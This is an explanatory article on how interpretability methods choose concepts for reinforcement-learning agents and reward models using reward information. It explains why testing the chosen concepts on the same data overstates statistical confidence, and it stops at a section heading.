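# Interpretability claims after concepts were chosen with knowledge of the reward

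## What is being claimed, and what did the selector know?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system behaves as it does. Many of its explanations consist of concepts. A concept is a human-readable property of an input or a situation, such as "the ball is above the paddle" or "this sentence is in French", that is present or absent or has a value. The full list of candidate concepts is called the concept bank. Nobody can make sense of hundreds of concepts at once, so a selector cuts the bank down to a shorter list. The selector was usually a researcher for a long time, but increasingly it is an algorithm or a language model that chooses using some information about what earns the system a reward.

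Knowing the reward may be harmless, or even helpful, when choosing concepts. It becomes a concern when someone then claims, with a stated level of confidence, that the chosen concepts drive the system's behaviour.

### A Pong player and its 228 concepts

Pong is an early video game, roughly table tennis seen from above, in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. An AI agent can learn it by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in the current state of the game. The agent receives a reward of 1 for getting the ball past the opponent and −1 for letting it through. A game runs to 21 points, so the final score, which is the sum of these rewards, lies between −21 and 21. Points are rare compared with moves, so researchers also use the Q-value, which is the total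 future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state, usually with distant rewards counting for less.

In most trained agents, the policy is inside a neural network and people can't read it directly. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) instead use concept-based policies, which compute actions from a set of chosen concepts. Their bank for Pong has 228 concepts, all derived from a handful of measurements: the heights of the two paddles, the position and velocity of the ball, the velocity of the opponent's paddle, and the offsets between paddles and ball. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about whether a measurement passes a threshold, such as whether the paddle's height is above zero. In the main experiments, the selector keeps a quarter of the bank by choosing concepts that separate states with different Q-values.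 This leaves 57 concepts, which is still a lot for a person to keep in mind.

Concepts derived from the same measurement overlap heavily. In 200,000 steps of play, Raman and colleagues saw only 1,951 distinct combinations of answers to the 228 questions, out of a possible 2<sup>228</sup>. So if one concept correlates with reward, several of its neighbours in the bank probably do too, and which of them is shortlisted may not mean much.

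Some concepts are named only after they are found in a model. To look inside language models, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that rebuilds the model's internal activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation vector *h* by *b* + *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero, and training balances the squared error of the approximation against a penalty on using too many entries. Each column of *D* is a direction, and each direction with its coefficient is an SAE feature. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate the feature and proposes a name, such as "French text". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat such a name as a hypothesis that needs testing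 on new examples. They also warn that a specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent.

### Four claims

An explanation that lists "the ball is above the paddle" might mean any of four things, which require very different evidence.

1. The concept goes with reward. This reward link needs an association in recorded play, between the concept and the rewards or Q-values, that is too strong to put down to luck.
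2. The concept goes with the model's actions. The action link needs the same sort of evidence, with the agent's recorded moves in place of the rewards.
3. Changing the concept changes the actions. This causal claim needs an intervention: someone moves the ball, or edits the concept's value inside the agent, keeps the rest fixed and watches what the agent does.
4. The listed concepts account for the behaviour, and nothing important is missing. This completeness claim needs a list that predicts the agent's behaviour in situations unlike those it came from, plus a serious search for concepts that are not on it.

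The reward link is mostly a fact about Pong, because having the ball level with the paddle helps any player, even one that never looks at the ball. The explanation starts to be about this particular agent only when it includes the action link, and it covers what the agent uses only when it includes the causal claim.

*Prism* (2026), a paper on agents that play Go, gives evidence for the causal claim. For each of 500 board positions, the researchers overrode the agent's assigned concept with five alternatives and counted how often the chosen move changed. They also replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept was active. For a concept active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%, but for most of the others the loss was under 5%. The override is the more direct test, because random moves in a class of positions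 will hurt if good play matters there, whether or not the concept's label produces that play.

The new agent has a concept-based policy, which computes its actions from the listed concepts, so the list is complete for that agent by design. There is no such guarantee for the earlier agent, an ordinary trained network whose Q-values were used to choose the concepts. Even for the new agent, completeness does not mean that all 57 concepts matter.

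Pong also provides a real case in which one claim holds and another doesn't. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary neural network agents on the game, along with agents whose policies are readable decision trees. A tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height tracks the ball's with a correlation above 99%.

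Suppose someone explains that agent with "the ball is above the paddle". The concept correlates with both reward and the agent's actions, since the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at about the same height. Any amount of recorded normal play would confirm both correlations. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, their agents dropped to the level of random play. These included the network agents, whose importance maps (pictures of which parts of the screen affect the network's output) had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

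Hiding a paddle is a crude intervention, since a network might play badly just because the picture looks unfamiliar. A gentler variation keeps the opponent on the screen but freezes it while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe this variation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and report that altering the opponent's behaviour also hurts the agents' performance. They argue that for agents with black-box networks, changing the environment is the only way to expose such a shortcut. With the decision trees, reading the policy raised the suspicion of a shortcut, and altering the game confirmed it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

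### What the usual statistics promise

Evidence for the reward link and the action link is usually a p-value or a confidence interval. Both are easiest to understand through a null concept, which has no real relation to the outcome being tested and should include examples like "The rally began on an even-numbered frame".

Suppose an agent wins half its rallies overall but happens to win 61 of the 100 rallies where the null concept holds. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the concept is null. Here, it is the chance that 100 tosses of a fair coin give 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer, which is about 3.5%. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true winning rate, computed by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For these rallies, it runs from about 51% to 71%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

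So both calculations wrongly suggest that even-numbered frames bring luck, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of null concepts that a test wrongly flags. The usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05, is meant to keep that rate to 5% at most. In a bank of 228 null concepts, the test could still wrongly flag as many as 11 on average.

All these guarantees assume that somebody fixed the question before looking at the data. They can fail badly if someone used the data to choose the concept. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated datasets in which no candidate had a real signal and selected the candidate with the highest estimate in each. A nominal 90% interval for the selected candidate contained the true value in under 1% of the datasets.

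### The reward rule and the reward data

Much therefore depends on what the selector knew, meaning whatever information went into the choice. The reward rule is the function or description that specifies what earns reward, such as a point for each ball past the opponent. Anyone can learn it without watching a rally. Reward data are the rewards, labels or value estimates recorded in a particular sample, such as which of those 100 rallies the agent won.

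To tell whether a selector relied on the reward rule or the reward data, it helps to ask whether its list of concepts would change if the same agent played the same number of games again with different luck. A selector that had only the rule would return the same list, but one that had the data might not, because it responded partly to luck.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system whose selector knew the reward rule. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a written description of each environment and some sample images. For the Atari game Skiing, they explained in the description that the skier should pass through all the gates quickly and loses five seconds for each one missed, but they included no recorded rewards. They asked GPT-4o to choose features 50 times and kept the most common answer, which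 had seven features: three coordinates for the next gate, two for the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways position and speed. They then trained a policy on these features.

Raman and colleagues' selector, by contrast, had reward data. It compared Q-values that a network had learned from recorded transitions and rewards, using 200,000 steps of the trained agent's play. Raman and colleagues judged the chosen concepts by training new policies on them and measuring the scores. An analyst would mislead readers by instead using the same 200,000 steps to compute a p-value for the link between each of the 57 chosen concepts and the Q-values, then reporting the results as if the concepts had been chosen independently of those data.

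*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) compares both kinds of selector on ordinary data tables, where the label to predict plays the part of the reward. The language models saw column names and summary figures such as means and ranges, but no rows or labels. The classical selectors were statistical procedures that used the labels. In the main comparison, the researchers fitted these procedures to each whole dataset before splitting it, so the selectors had seen the labels later used to grade them. The researchers recognised this asymmetry and ran a stricter comparison in which the classical selectors saw only the training rows and kept about a third of the columns. The best classical selector still scored 0.890, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.799 for a small language model fine-tuned for the task. Using labels evidently gives a selector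 real information as well as chance patterns.

The language models relied on the column names. When Memar and colleagues replaced the names in a Parkinson's disease dataset with neutral ones, the share of variation that the selected columns could predict fell from 71% to 30%. When they shuffled the names among the columns of a house-price dataset, the model's new selection shared no underlying data columns with its old one.

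The selector may have reasoned from the meaning of the words, or it may have remembered the tables, which were public. The drop in performance after renaming is consistent with both explanations. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes public datasets from the same repositories as almost certainly present in language models' training text, and cites earlier work showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables verbatim. A model that had learned the house-price table in training could recognise it by its column names, even with the dataset's title masked, and recall which columns were associated with price. A selector that was nominally given only the rule may therefore have already seen the reward data, including the labels, during training.

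Recall is unlikely to explain everything. *LLM-FE* (2025), which uses a language model to invent new columns, reports modest but consistent gains on datasets confirmed to be absent from the model's training. But its method mixes the two sorts of knowledge in another way, because it scores each proposed column by how much it improves predictions and bases the next proposals on the highest-scoring columns. The labels therefore shape the list even if the model never memorised them.

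Games are somewhat safer in this respect. A language model may well have read the manual for Atari Skiing, and iTRACE uses environments chosen to limit help from that kind of memory. But the manual gives the reward rule, and no model can have memorised rallies or ski runs that an agent played after the model's training ended.

The selector may have known the rule, the data, or a mixture of the two that is hard to establish. The explanation built on its list may make any of four claims, from a link with the reward to completeness. Which of these claims does each kind of knowledge weaken, and are all four unaffected if the selector never saw a recorded reward?

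## How do current systems use the reward to pick concepts?

Published systems differ mainly in when they use the reward. Some use reward data to choose concepts from a fixed bank. Others tell a language model the reward rule and let it write the bank. A third kind builds the bank without knowledge of the reward and uses the rewards only when reporting on the bank. The 57 Pong concepts came from a system of the first kind, whose mathematics is explicit enough to follow in full.

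### Which states can an agent afford to confuse?

Raman and colleagues call their method Decision-Relevant Selection, or DRS. An agent that sees only the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions can't distinguish two states with the same answers, so it has to act the same way in both. This is harmless if the same move is best in both, but if the paddle should move up in one and down in the other, the agent will get one of them wrong. A good list therefore separates states that require different moves and can merge the rest.

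Two definitions make this precise. The Q-distance between two states *s* and *s*′ is the largest gap between their Q-values for any one action *a*:

*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max<sub>*a*</sub> |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|

The abstraction error of a list, written ε, is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the list fails to separate.

Raman and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. An agent stands on one of four squares in a loop, numbered 1 to 4, and can move left, move right or stay. Each step on square 1 or 3 earns one point, and steps on the other squares earn nothing. The bank has two concepts, "the number is even" and "the number is divisible by 3", and the list has room for one. The totals in the paper match a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a point counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later.

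On square 1 or 3, the best plan is to stay there forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On square 2 or 4, the best plan is to step to a neighbouring square and stay there, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four squares is 9.5. An agent that knows only whether its square's number is even can follow this plan exactly. Squares 1 and 3 have the same Q-values, as do squares 2 and 4, so the abstraction error is 0.

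An agent that knows only whether its number is divisible by 3 can recognise square 3, but must act the same way on the other three squares. Its best policy is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches square 3, even though this means leaving square 1, where it was earning points. The average total falls to about 9.1. Staying put has a Q-value of 10 on square 1 and 8.1 on square 2, so the Q-distance between the two squares is 1.9, which is also the abstraction error.

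### From four squares to Pong

There are more than 10<sup>54</sup> ways to choose 57 concepts from 228, and judging even one list by its results means training a policy. Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. DRS instead solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here they are all 0 or 1. One unknown per concept records whether it is on the list, and one unknown *Y* per pair of states records whether the pair counts as separated. The programme minimises the total Q-distance of the pairs that remain together,

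Σ *D*(*s*, *s*′) × (1 − *Y*(*s*, *s*′)),

under four constraints:

- The list has at most *k* concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if the two states differ on at least one chosen concept.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
- Of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently, at least a share ρ must count as separated.

Pong has too many states to list, so Raman and colleagues treated recorded states as one if they had the same answers to all 228 questions. This left 1,951 combinations of answers, which make about 1.9 million pairs. Selecting concepts took under ten minutes, while training a policy can take hours.

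This procedure uses reward data in two places. The first is the training of the Q-values, which moves the network's estimate for each action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The second is the last constraint, which uses the recorded moves of an agent that learned from rewards. Reusing the recording would therefore compromise tests of both the action link and the reward link.

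### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee limits how much an agent can lose by seeing only the chosen concepts. From any starting state, the best policy with full information earns at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

more than the best policy based on the list. In the four-square example, this is 0 for "the number is even", so that concept loses nothing. For "divisible by 3" it is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although nobody can earn more than 10 in this game and the true loss is at most 0.9. Raman and colleagues took the bound from earlier work on merging states, and they say that a tighter one is hard to get. It gives a reason to prefer a small abstraction error, but the number itself means little unless the error is tiny.

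A second theorem states that when ρ is 0, the integer programme's solution has the smallest abstraction error of any list of *k* concepts.

The third theorem bounds the effect of mistakes in the Q-values, which matters because the selector only has estimates. Suppose no estimate is off by more than δ, for any state or action. A Q-distance compares two estimates, so it is off by at most 2δ, and so is the abstraction error of any list. The selector may underestimate the error of the list it picks by up to 2δ and overestimate that of the best list by up to 2δ, so the list it picks can be worse than the best one by at most 4δ. In the four-square example, the two concepts' errors differ by 1.9, so DRS can't choose the wrong one as long as δ is below 0.475.

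This is reassuring about performance, but it leaves two gaps about the concepts themselves. First, the theorem takes δ as given and doesn't establish how much recorded play would make it small. A network can be accurate on average and still be far off in a state it rarely encountered. Second, the guarantee covers the list as a whole. Two lists with different concepts may have almost the same abstraction error, and which one DRS returns may then depend on chance differences in the recorded play. Such near-ties are probably common in Pong, where many concepts overlap.

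The second and third theorems also don't cover the version of DRS used in the experiments. Raman and colleagues dropped the constraint about larger Q-distances because it was too strict in practice, and set ρ to 0.75. The first bound still holds for any list DRS returns, but that list might not have the smallest abstraction error.

### How well the lists performed

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments: Pong, the Atari game Boxing, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid (finding a key and opening a door) and Glucose (choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient). They kept a quarter of each bank and trained the new policies six times, starting from different random numbers (seeds) each time.

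DRS has been compared with three simpler selectors. The random selector picks concepts at random. The variance selector picks concepts that split the states most evenly between yes and no. It uses no Q-values, although the states still come from a trained agent's play. The greedy selector picks concepts that leave the least spread in Q-values within the "yes" states and within the "no" states.

When the policies received the true value of every concept, DRS did best in four of the five environments, beating the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in Glucose, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In a second experiment, which left out Glucose, a neural network predicted the concepts from the screen and made some mistakes. DRS and a variant that allows for such mistakes were best or close to best in all four environments, including Pong. Raman and colleagues suggest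 that the concepts chosen for Pong are robust to uncertainty. This may explain why DRS did better in Pong in the second experiment, but not why it did poorly with the true values.

The gains in CartPole and MiniGrid may be slightly overstated, because Raman and colleagues compared settings for DRS in those same two environments. But DRS seems to work even when the agent that supplies its Q-values and moves is mediocre. In MiniGrid, it still reached the best possible score when that agent had trained for only 100,000 steps, while the greedy and variance selectors were at least 18% worse.

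A person can also correct a concept-based policy as it plays by overriding concept values that the network got wrong. Raman and colleagues simulated this by correcting half of the chosen concepts at random. The DRS policies then scored 87% higher than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% higher in CartPole, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing. These corrections change concepts deliberately, but Raman and colleagues measured the score, not which concept altered which move.

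Raman and colleagues claim that policies built on DRS's lists perform well, not that any individual concept is statistically significant. Treating a concept's place on the list of 57 as proof that it is linked to reward goes further than their claim. In Pong, with perfect concept values, even the list's performance is weak evidence of such a link.

### When the rewards change nothing

In MiniGrid, a selector apparently did need the reward data. DRS kept on average three of the four concepts about which way the agent was facing, while the variance and greedy selectors passed over them. An agent can hardly navigate without these concepts.

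A dataset of bird photographs gave the opposite result. It has 312 concepts, such as wing colour, and most earlier work used 112 of them, picked by hand. The species label takes the place of the reward, and the distance between two photographs is 1 if their species differ and 0 otherwise. When set to select 112 concepts, DRS selected the same ones. With only 80, its accuracy was within 0.6% of that of the hand-picked set.

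The variance selector, which ignores the labels, also chose the same 112 concepts, so agreement with the human choice can't show that the labels helped. Raman and colleagues explain that the concepts that best predict the species are also the ones that vary most. A researcher who had committed to the variance selector in advance would have ended up with an identical list and could still have used every label to test it.

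### Asking a language model for the bank

DRS needs someone to supply the concept bank. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores a set of concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. A concept-based policy computes its actions in much the same way. Early concept bottleneck models needed people to mark which concepts were present in each training image. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) removed that work by having GPT-3 write the concepts.

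*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers give GPT-3 each class name and ask which features matter most for recognising that class. They pool the answers and discard unsuitable ones, including concepts that seem to be absent from the training images. They judge this with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The procedure has changed little since. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) asks GPT-4 for the important features of each class and the things commonly seen around it, then removes concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name or hardly visible in the images.

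In this route, the language model gets the rule, in the form of the class names. The filters use images but no class labels. Different photographs of the same birds would therefore produce the same bank, apart from a few concepts near the filter's threshold. The bank could still change from one run to the next, because GPT-3's answers are partly random. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the model sometimes omits concepts that are important for a class. They recommend working with a human expert where the subject needs special knowledge. The randomness doesn't harm a later statistical test, because it is unrelated to which labels turned up in the sample. The omissions are more serious for anyone who claims the bank is complete.

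But "label-free" refers only to concept labels. The classifier's last layer still learns from class labels how much weight to give each concept. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that this layer can also limit the number of concepts by forcing most weights to zero. If the published explanation lists only the concepts with non-zero weights, then the training data determined which concepts were listed, even though a language model generated the concept bank from the rule. LLM-FE and Bayesian concept search also use the labels to guide which concepts the language model proposes next.

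In reinforcement learning, the reward might also affect what a concept means. *GRAIL* (2026) starts with concepts that a person has named, such as "left", and has a language model write a rough definition of each. These definitions guide the agent as it learns what each concept means in its environment. Since the agent is learning to earn reward at the same time, the concepts may depend on the reward data even though their names are fixed.

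### Picking features by what people preferred

For language models, the reward often comes from human preferences. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then use the reward model's scores as the reward in training. The recorded choices are the reward data, and the candidate concepts are often SAE features.

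Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used preference labels to pick the features in *SparseRM*. They ran preferred and rejected answers through a language model and computed, for each SAE feature, the share of preferred answers on which it was active minus the share of rejected ones. They kept the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest. They then trained a small network to score answers from how strongly the model's activations pointed in these 256 directions. Each of the three datasets had only about 1,000 labelled training examples, so chance could easily have affected which features were selected.

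The resulting reward model chose the preferred answer 94.4% of the time on a safety dataset, 90.2% on a set of adversarial prompts and 93.6% on a test of truthfulness. When Liu and colleagues used random directions instead, the figures were 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Choosing features by preference labels raised accuracy on all three by between 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points, but most of the accuracy evidently doesn't depend on those particular features, probably because 256 directions of almost any sort preserve much of what the model has encoded about an answer. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that any one of the 256 features has a special connection with human preference.

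In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues first trained an SAE without preference labels, on about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text. They then froze the SAE, attached it halfway up a language model and discarded the layers above. They computed the reward as a weighted sum of the active features, *r* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>*, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight, and learned the weights from some 80,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, GPT-4o described the features from passages that activated them, and the researchers sorted the features into positive ones, such as "ethical considerations", and negative ones.

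The reward data determined the weights of these features and may also have changed which text they respond to, because preference training adjusted the layers below the SAE. The SAE itself stayed the same, but its input changed. The explanation of the reward model itself still holds, since the model's score is that weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues could also change the weights of safety-related features and see the expected shift in scores, with little effect elsewhere. But a weight fitted to one set of choices isn't enough to establish whether people in general like "ethical considerations".

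### Bringing in the labels last

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the preference labels only after they had named the features. They studied seven preference datasets, including LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and a collection of Reddit comments. For each pair of answers, they took the difference between the two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They trained a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset, with 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of some property and negative when the second does.

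GPT-5 then looked at pairs with high values and described what distinguished the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check each description, a smaller model used it to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers measured the correlation between its judgments and the feature, which they call fidelity. They discarded every feature whose fidelity was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested, which left an average of 19.6 of the 32. This filter tests whether the description fits the feature and doesn't use any information about which answer people preferred.

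Only after that did the preference labels come in. For each remaining feature, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

Pr(first answer preferred) = σ(α + *βz* + *λℓ*),

where *z* is the value of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in length between the answers, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient *β* measures the link with preference once length is accounted for. On LMArena, refusing the request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. On a dataset called Community Alignment, a focus on sustainability lowered it by 34.

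Movva and colleagues say that such features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them. This distinction matters for the sustainability result. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain it. The researchers read the examples and found sustainability advice in answers to unrelated questions, such as how to build a website, so people were probably rejecting it because it was irrelevant.

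Other evidence supports the features. Some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method never used. At least one of the four active features matched 60.4% of these explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The researchers also reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. This intervention on the training data shows that the pairs the feature picks out affect what a reward model learns.

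The features are far from complete, though. On average, they achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

This approach leaves the labels more suitable for a later test than the others do. Some label information leaks in, but only a little. Movva and colleagues also checked how well different numbers of features predicted the labels before settling on 32, but more features didn't predict better. HypotheSAEs, an earlier method from the same group, does use labels to choose its features.

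Even so, researchers can still use the labels to select features when they report results. In an earlier version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) listed all 22 LMArena features that passed the fidelity filter and corrected for testing 22 of them. Seven had a significant link with preference. For a separate check by outside experts, they ranked the features by the size of *β*, kept the top ten from each of five datasets and fitted a new regression to each set of ten. They did not mention using held-out data. In these regressions, 47 of the 50 features were significant, including eight of the ten from LMArena. The two regressions differ in other ways, and with so few candidates and such large datasets the ranking probably did little harm. But "eight out of ten" gives a very different impression from "seven out of 22", and those ten features were chosen because they had already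 done well on the same votes.

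## Why does testing chosen concepts on the same data overstate confidence?

A concept that does well in one sample usually does so partly by luck, and the more concepts a selector compares, the more luck tends to inflate the best one's result.

Suppose an analyst records 200 episodes (complete games) and, for each of the 228 concepts, correlates the final score with the share of time the concept held. Suppose also that all 228 are null concepts and independent of one another. The independence assumption is unrealistic, and dropping it will change the numbers a good deal.

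The p-value of a null concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 0.95 probability of being above 0.05. The probability that all 228 are above 0.05 is 0.95<sup>228</sup>, or about 1 in 120,000, so at least one false positive is practically certain.

The smallest p-value will usually be far below 0.05. It exceeds a given value *p* with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>228</sup>, so its median is about 0.003, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 in 200 episodes. In one sample out of five, the smallest p-value is below 0.001.

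The analyst could now write that scores are higher when more rallies begin on even-numbered frames (correlation 0.21, p = 0.003, 200 episodes). The arithmetic is correct, but 0.003 is the chance that a single null concept, named in advance, would show a correlation at least this strong. The chance that the best of 228 null concepts would do so is about 50%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/228, or about 0.0002, so a concept needs a correlation of about 0.26 to pass. The best null concept typically has a p-value 14 times that threshold, and the chance that any of the 228 passes falls to just under 5%. The correction also rejects more real links. A concept with a true correlation of 0.2 would pass the ordinary threshold in about 81% of samples but the corrected one in only 19%.

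### Overlapping concepts give fewer tries

The real concepts in Pong overlap heavily. In an extreme case, if the bank consisted of 12 groups of 19 identical concepts, the selector would have only 12 independent chances at a lucky result.

| Independent null concepts | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Median smallest p-value | Matching correlation in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
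| 12 | 46% | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| 57 | 95% | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| 228 | over 99.99% | 0.003 | 0.21 |

The bank's real size is probably between 12 and 228. The Bonferroni threshold for 228 tests is still safe because it doesn't require the tests to be independent, but it is stricter than necessary.

Overlap between concepts makes false positives occur in groups, though their average number is still about 11. With 12 groups of 19 concepts, more than half of all samples have no false positives and the others have 19 or more. An analyst who finds 19 related concepts all linked to the score may think they confirm one another, when all 19 links come from the same chance result.

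### Inflated effects and intervals that miss

Besides producing false positives, selection makes real links look stronger than they are, which statisticians call the winner's curse. In a simple example from *Tractable Post-Selection Maximum Likelihood Inference for the Lasso* (Meir and Drton, 2019), a researcher estimates an effect only if it is significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is smaller than the significance threshold, every estimate the researcher makes will exaggerate its size.

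In the Pong example, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant. A concept with a true correlation of 0.1 reaches that threshold in roughly 29% of samples, and in those samples its correlation averages about 0.18. With the Bonferroni correction, the concept passes in only about 1% of samples, but its reported correlation is then at least 0.26. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false positives but makes the estimates that pass more exaggerated.

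Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured the exaggeration in 1,000 simulated datasets of 40 observations each. One variable had a weak effect of 0.05 and seven had none. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their p-values. When it kept the variable that had an effect, the estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value.

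The third distortion affects confidence intervals. In another simulation with 20 null variables, Lukacs and colleagues used stepwise selection to keep those with p-values up to 0.15. The 95% intervals for the selected variables contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.05, they never contained it, because a 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05.

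An average over all samples can hide how unreliable the intervals are when the selector picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets with one real effect, four standard errors above zero, and a number of null candidates. The ordinary 90% interval for the top-ranked candidate contained its true value in 85% of all datasets, but in 94% of those where the real effect ranked first and 0% of those where a null candidate did. Even Bonferroni intervals, which are wider, contained the true value only 81% of the time when a null candidate ranked first.

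### Choosing a whole set

The bias grows when a selector chooses many concepts and an analyst then fits them all in one regression. The best of 228 null concepts, with its correlation of 0.21, explains only about 4% of the variation in scores. A regression on the 57 null concepts with the strongest correlations, fitted to the same 200 episodes, would explain about 54%. With 57 null concepts picked at random, it would explain about 29% through ordinary overfitting, which the standard test for a regression allows for. The test doesn't allow for the other 25 percentage points, which come from the selection.

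A selector that compares whole lists has even more ways to fit chance patterns in the data, because it can combine concepts whose chance patterns complement each other. The possible lists overlap too much to count as separate tries, but they still provide more chances of a lucky fit than 228 single concepts do.

The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the problem in 1983 with a regression on pure noise. He generated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 unrelated variables, fitted a regression to all 50, then fitted a second regression using only the variables with p-values below 0.25. Freedman did this ten times, and Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in the blog post *Freedman’s paradox* (2017). In those 1,000 runs, the overall p-value averaged 0.50 for the first regression, as expected for noise, and 0.011 for the second.

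The second regression looked more impressive even though it explained less of the variation, 31% on average compared with 50%. This was because it used only about a quarter of the variables. The first test accounted for all 50 variables, but the second accounted only for the dozen or so kept from the first round, as if nobody had tried the others. A regression on Raman and colleagues' 57 concepts, tested on the recording that supplied them, would likewise fail to account for the 171 rejected concepts.

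### The question changes with the list

In a regression, a concept's coefficient measures how the outcome changes with that concept while the other included concepts stay fixed. Changing the list of concepts therefore changes the quantity being estimated, so a concept has no single true link with the score. *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with people's likelihood of buying a high-tech gadget. Younger people might be less likely to buy one overall, because they tend to have less money, but more likely than older people with the same income. The coefficient for age would then change sign when income is added to the regression, and both coefficients would be correct because they measure different relationships.

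Something similar would happen with the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of about 0.99. Suppose the agent's move depends only on the opponent's paddle, with a coefficient of 1 when both heights are on the same scale. The ball's height then gets a coefficient of about 0.99 in a regression on its own, but 0 in a regression that includes both heights. No amount of data would settle which coefficient is right, because the first shows whether the ball's height predicts the move and the second shows whether it improves the prediction once the paddle's height is known.

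With *p* candidate concepts, each one can appear in 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> lists and can have a different coefficient in each, so there can be as many as *p* × 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> different coefficients. That is 12 for three concepts and about 10<sup>71</sup> for 228. If the concepts in the bank are completely uncorrelated, each one has the same coefficient in every list.

A new recording might lead the selector to swap one concept for a close neighbour, which would slightly change what the coefficients of the remaining concepts mean. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the coefficient of "the ball is above the paddle" without either having made an error. Berk and colleagues also argue that a rejected concept has no coefficient in the chosen regression, rather than a coefficient of zero, so its absence is not evidence that it has no link with the outcome.

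A coefficient can also depend on which situations the data contain. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the example of an outcome that equals *x*² plus noise. The best straight line has a slope of 1 if *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, −1 if it is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and 0 if it is spread evenly between −1 and 1. An agent retrained on a shorter list of concepts may visit different states, so the same concept could get a different coefficient even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

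### Circular analysis in brain imaging

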